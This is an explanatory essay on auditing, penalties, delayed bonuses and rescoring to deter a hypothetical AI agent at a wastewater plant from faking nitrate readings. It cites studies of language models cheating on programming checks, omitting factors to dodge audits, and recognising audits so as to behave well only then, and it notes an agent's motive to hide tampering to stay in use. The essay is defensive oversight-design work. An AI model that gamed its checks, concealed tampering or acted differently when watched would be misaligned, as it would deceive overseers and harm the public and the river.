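| Decoupled approval | Accurate ratings of actions not taken, and tampering that affects all ratings alike | A game character in a simulated 3D world |
| Short-sighted training with approval, including MONA | An overseer who can foresee the effects of a step, and steps too small to contain a whole scheme | The same 3D world, and language models |
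| Storing detected cheats in removable parameters | A detector that catches some of the cheating | Small language models |
| Checking reasoning alongside results, as in Trade-R1 | Evidence to check against, and a judge that the agent cannot fool | A language model with 8 billion parameters |

The most practical choice for the plant's developer is probably to stop counting the $50,000 bonus as reward and train the agent on engineers' ratings of individual work orders. The developer can then consider the measured nitrate when deciding whether the agent is good enough to use. It should make that decision rarely, because repeatedly discarding agents with high readings and keeping those with low ones would also favour an agent that uses the hose.

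## Audits, delayed payment and penalties

Training cannot guarantee that an agent will never order the hose, so the city still has to check the plant's readings against the river occasionally. In an audit, the city does this with a trusted reading that is too expensive to take every month. For example, a laboratory working for the city could sample the outfall itself for several days in a month the city picks at random.

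### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the city audits 10% of months, and an audit catches tampering 80% of the time. The city then catches a faked month with probability 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%, and the operator keeps the $50,000 bonus the other 92% of the time. Tampering loses money on average only if the penalty *F*, which comes on top of losing the bonus, satisfies

0.08 × *F* > 0.92 × $50,000,

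or *F* > $575,000. An operator that tampers every month for a year has a 63% chance of getting caught at least once, since 1 − 0.92<sup>12</sup> = 0.63.

| Months audited | Penalty needed | Chance of catching a year of monthly tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,200,000 | 39% |
| 10% | $575,000 | 63% |
| 25% | $200,000 | 93% |
| 50% | $75,000 | 99.8% |

More audits may be easier to arrange than a bigger penalty. If an audit costs $5,000, auditing each plant in 25% of months instead of 10% adds about $9,000 a year per plant and cuts the necessary penalty by $375,000.

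*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples of real penalty rules. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times the turnover of the illegal exports, and Virginia charges toll evaders the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. In the paper's model, the penalty includes returning the original gain. On that basis the city needs a penalty of $625,000, or 12.5 times the bonus, so even a tenfold fine would be too small.

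Regulators often cannot fine that much. By law, Ofwat can impose a penalty of at most 10% of a company's relevant turnover. For Southern Water's misreporting it settled on £37.7 million, or 6.7%, and let the company pay most of this as rebates on customers' bills. The company also had to return the £91.2 million in penalties it had avoided. If those had been the only consequences, misreporting would have made financial sense as long as the chance of getting caught was below 91.2/(91.2 + 37.7), or 71%. At the legal maximum, the threshold would have been about 62%. Criminal prosecution lowers the threshold further, but it can take years. *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2026), from July 2026, deals with incidents in July 2019, which the company had also failed to report properly. A developer would have replaced an AI agent several times in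 those seven years.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent

An AI agent owns nothing, so it cannot pay $575,000. The city can make the operator liable, stop using the agent, or have the developer retrain it.

Liability works as calculated above, provided the operator can pay. A company that exists only to run one plant may go bankrupt instead, so the city should ask for a bond or an insurance policy before work starts. The contract should also pass some of the penalty to the developer, because the operator has little control over how the agent learned.

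Withdrawing the agent protects the river and loses the developer a customer, but it is doubtful that withdrawal would deter the agent itself. An agent trying to stay in use would have a reason to hide its tampering, and replacing it with another copy of the same model would change little.

Retraining is the closest thing to a penalty on the agent. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the economist Gary Becker's theory of crime to AI systems, replacing fines with changes to a model's weights. They call a model "incentivized" to do something only if training makes that behaviour more likely, a definition that doesn't require the model to think about rewards.

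Retraining discourages tampering only if detected tampering scores worse than an honest failure. In the earlier example of GRPO, the agent attempted a difficult month eight times, and only the attempt with the hose scored 1. If an audit exposes the hose and the developer lowers that score to 0, all eight attempts score the same and training changes nothing. If the developer lowers it to −1 instead, the hose attempt is 7/8 below average and each honest attempt is 1/8 above, so the agent becomes less likely to order the hose.

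*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits with penalties on a 4-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on about a quarter of its programming attempts. An attempt that passed a quick check scored 3.5, and an honest failure scored 0.5. A full set of tests served as the audit, and a caught cheat scored −2.5. The researchers audited a third of the passes, starting with problems where few attempts had passed, because a cheat gains most when other attempts at the same problem fail. Cheating fell almost to zero. When they audited a fixed number of such problems but scored caught cheats as ordinary failures, the model was still cheating in 46% of attempts near the end of training.

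Random audits with the same −2.5 penalty also failed, leaving cheating at 36–56%, compared with 53% in a run without audits. The audit arithmetic suggests why. With a one-third chance of an audit, a cheat scored about

2/3 × 3.5 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = 1.5

on average, which is still better than 0.5 for failing honestly. The penalty would have had to take the score below −5.5. On a set of number puzzles, Li and colleagues did scale the penalty up to match the audit rate, and random audits then reduced cheating to below 1%. But the model solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than one trained with targeted audits, apparently because large, rare penalties make training erratic.

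Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found a similar drawback. They trained small models to score well with an imperfect automatic grader, and used better graders for audits. They kept the product of the audit rate and the fine constant, so Becker's theory would predict equal deterrence. AI judges then compared each model's answers with those it gave before this training.

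| Audits during training | Share of comparisons the trained model won |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, severe fine | 67.2% |
| 5% of answers, unearned reward taken back but no fine | 68.0% |
| 20% of answers, fine one-tenth as large | 71.4% |

A developer should therefore prefer frequent, mild penalties where audits use few resources, as in a simulated plant. Penalties may still teach the agent to evade the auditor, as happened with the apple-collecting agents that learned to move the blocks in small steps.

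### Which months to audit

Auditing only months that look suspicious, such as those averaging between 9 and 10 mg/L, saves money, but an agent that knows this will fake an average of 6 mg/L. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a simulated agent that reported which factors had influenced an answer and chose its reports to maximise its score. It left out 37% of the factors when the chance of an audit depended on its report, but reported all of them truthfully when audits were independent of the report. Under a mixed rule with a minimum 10% chance of a random audit, it reported about 98% of them truthfully.

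Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with a rule that audited any answer on which two graders disagreed by more than a set threshold. Both improved the answers by about the same amount per audit. Under the rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold. This might mean the model was learning to avoid audits, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance. The share of answers the rule selected also grew from 5% to 8.2%, so it required more audits.

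The city could audit one month in ten, chosen at random, and add months when the methanol dose was too low to explain the readings. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends the same combination, so that agents cannot behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The city would need to limit the number of added audits. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) warn in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that automatic monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence when people have to review everything it flags.

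The city should also fix the minimum number of audits in advance. Suppose an auditor earns $5,000 for each case of tampering it catches, pays $500 for each audit, and decides when to audit. Auditing is worthwhile only if tampering occurs in at least one month in ten. In the simplest version of the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, tampering then settles at 10%, however severe the penalty, and a larger penalty makes the auditor check less often. The city can avoid this by paying for a set number of audits, whatever they find.

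### Who pays the auditor

Auditors can falsify results too, especially if the company they audit pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. A factory could buy a report for as little as $200–300, often less than it cost to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

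1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

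The researchers also rechecked some factories still audited under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Many of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

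The new rules cut false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. This drop probably depended on the regulator acting on bad reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

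Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Separate evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Some false reporting continued.

The city should therefore not let the plant's operator choose the laboratory or pay it directly. All the operators could pay into a fund that covers the testing, and the city could assign laboratories at random. It could also send part of some samples to a second laboratory. A developer that hires a firm to evaluate its own AI agent creates the same conflict of interest as in the Gujarat factory audits, even if the developer and the firm are both honest.

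### Audits that nobody can recognise

An honest auditor can still get a misleading result if the plant behaves differently during the audit. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that did this in official emissions tests. According to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*).

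A laboratory test could fail to detect the excess emissions even with perfectly accurate instruments, because the cars really were clean during the test. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) found the evidence by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The project received about $69,000 in funding, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

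The US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation in September 2015, 16 months after the road study. It also told manufacturers that it would add checks for such software to its tests (Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*). The organisation that commissioned the road study had noted that European officials were already working to add road tests to the approval process for new cars (ICCT, 2014).

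The wastewater agent might recognise an audit from a technician's name in the gate log and order extra methanol that day. If it recognises three audits out of four, the chance of catching a faked month falls from 8% to 2%, and the necessary penalty rises to $2.45 million. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) explain in *Blindfold* that an audit cannot tip the agent off if the overseer draws it by lot only after the agent has committed to its actions. The city could place a sealed automatic sampler out of reach of the crew's hose and have it fill a bottle every day. Every day would then look the same to the agent, because the city would pick the bottles to test only after the month ends.

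### Holding back part of the bonus

Some evidence arrives only after the bonus is due. The city could pay $20,000 at the end of the month and hold the other $30,000 for three months, until it has the laboratory's results and the downstream station's data.

The city can also withhold a bonus more easily than it can collect a penalty. Suppose it keeps all twelve bonuses until the end of the year, and one proven case of tampering forfeits them all. An operator that has passed eleven months honestly is sure of $550,000 if it doesn't fake the twelfth. If it does, it has a 92% chance of getting $600,000, which averages $552,000. Faking is still profitable, but only by $2,000, and auditing 11% of months instead of 10% would make it unprofitable. The rule is much weaker against an operator that fakes every month, because that operator has no honest bonuses to lose and still has a 37% chance of collecting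 $600,000. The city would need a separate bond to deter it.

In 2019, Southern Water agreed not to pay staff bonuses for personal targets on wastewater compliance if the company as a whole missed its wastewater commitments.

Holding back $30,000 for three months costs the operator about $600 at 8% annual interest, and the operator will probably ask for a larger bonus to compensate.

The agent's developer gets feedback later and finds it harder to interpret. After three months, the agent has issued thousands of orders, and the developer may be unable to tell which of them mattered. Many training methods also give less weight to later rewards. With a discount of 1% per hour, a reward that arrives after 90 days has less than a billionth of its original value. The developer can avoid the discount by storing the records and training on them once the final score is in, but by then they may come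 from an outdated version of the agent. Training on the early score at reduced weight is a reasonable compromise if the developer keeps a copy of the model from before each update, since subtracting a reward later does not undo what the model learned from it.

### Responding to a suspected false reading

If the downstream station contradicts the probes in June, the city will not yet know whether the agent ran the hose, a rival interfered with the station or an instrument failed. The city and the operator should agree beforehand on a procedure for handling such a conflict, because afterwards each will prefer the rule that favours it.

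1. Freeze the score. The city stops paying bonuses and the developer stops training on new results, while the plant keeps treating sewage under staff supervision. The freeze needs a time limit, or a rival could keep it in place by raising one doubt after another.
2. Preserve the data. The city copies the raw readings, maintenance orders, access logs and payment records to storage that neither the agent nor the operator can change. It also secures the stored bottles, and the developer saves the exact version of the model that was running.
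3. Switch to another source. The replacement has to be independent of the suspected fault, so new probes in the same pipe would not be enough.
4. Rescore past periods. The city works back from June to the last month it can trust. If the tampering began once and then continued, testing the middle bottle first and halving the range each time finds the start among 24 monthly bottles in at most five tests. If it came and went, the city has to test them all.
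5. Exclude tainted results from training. The developer removes the affected months and returns to a copy of the model from before the first of them. Deleting the records alone would leave the habits that the agent learned from them.

Rescoring will not always give a clear answer. Southern Water had to restate its performance for 2010 to 2017. Utility Week's *Breakdown* reports that there were 584 events in which no wastewater was flowing for a sampler to collect, and that the company judged it "highly probable" that 99 of them were artificial. If no evidence survives for a month, the city should mark that month as unknown and the developer should leave it out of training.

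The response should also depend on the strength of the evidence. A single odd reading justifies more tests, and a confirmed mismatch might justify taking away the agent's right to issue maintenance orders. A penalty should require proof of tampering and of who was responsible.

### Whether to take back money already paid

If audits show that the plant failed in March, the city should take back March's bonus because the operator did not earn it. The $575,000 figure assumes that a caught tamperer also loses the bonus. If an outsider falsified the reading, the operator should return the bonus but pay no penalty. The same principle requires the city to pay the operator $50,000 for any month in which a rival falsified the reading to show a failure.

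The argument for making payments final is that people need to know when money is theirs. The operator has already spent the March bonus on wages and suppliers, and its bank may have lent against it. If payments can be challenged indefinitely, a city short of money has a reason to dispute old ones, and the evidence gets worse with time. Polymarket's refusal to give refunds after the disputed Ukraine vote at least let the winners keep their money.

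A time limit on reclaiming bonuses is a sensible compromise, but a short one favours operators that tamper for a long time. An operator that tampers from the start, with an 8% chance of being caught each month, collects an average of 12.5 false bonuses, or $625,000, before an audit exposes it. The table shows how much of this it would keep if the city could reclaim only the most recent months' bonuses.

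| Months the city can reclaim | Average amount the operator keeps |
|---|---|
| 6 | $379,000 |
| 12 | $230,000 |
| 24 | $85,000 |

The city could have one year to reclaim payments made because of honest mistakes, and longer when it can prove that the operator or its agent tampered. It should take the money from held-back bonuses and the bond first, and should not reclaim any from suppliers or employees.

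Contract terms can't undo every consequence of an agent's actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some actions may be impossible to reverse. Even if the city recovers the March bonus, it can't remove the nitrate from the river.
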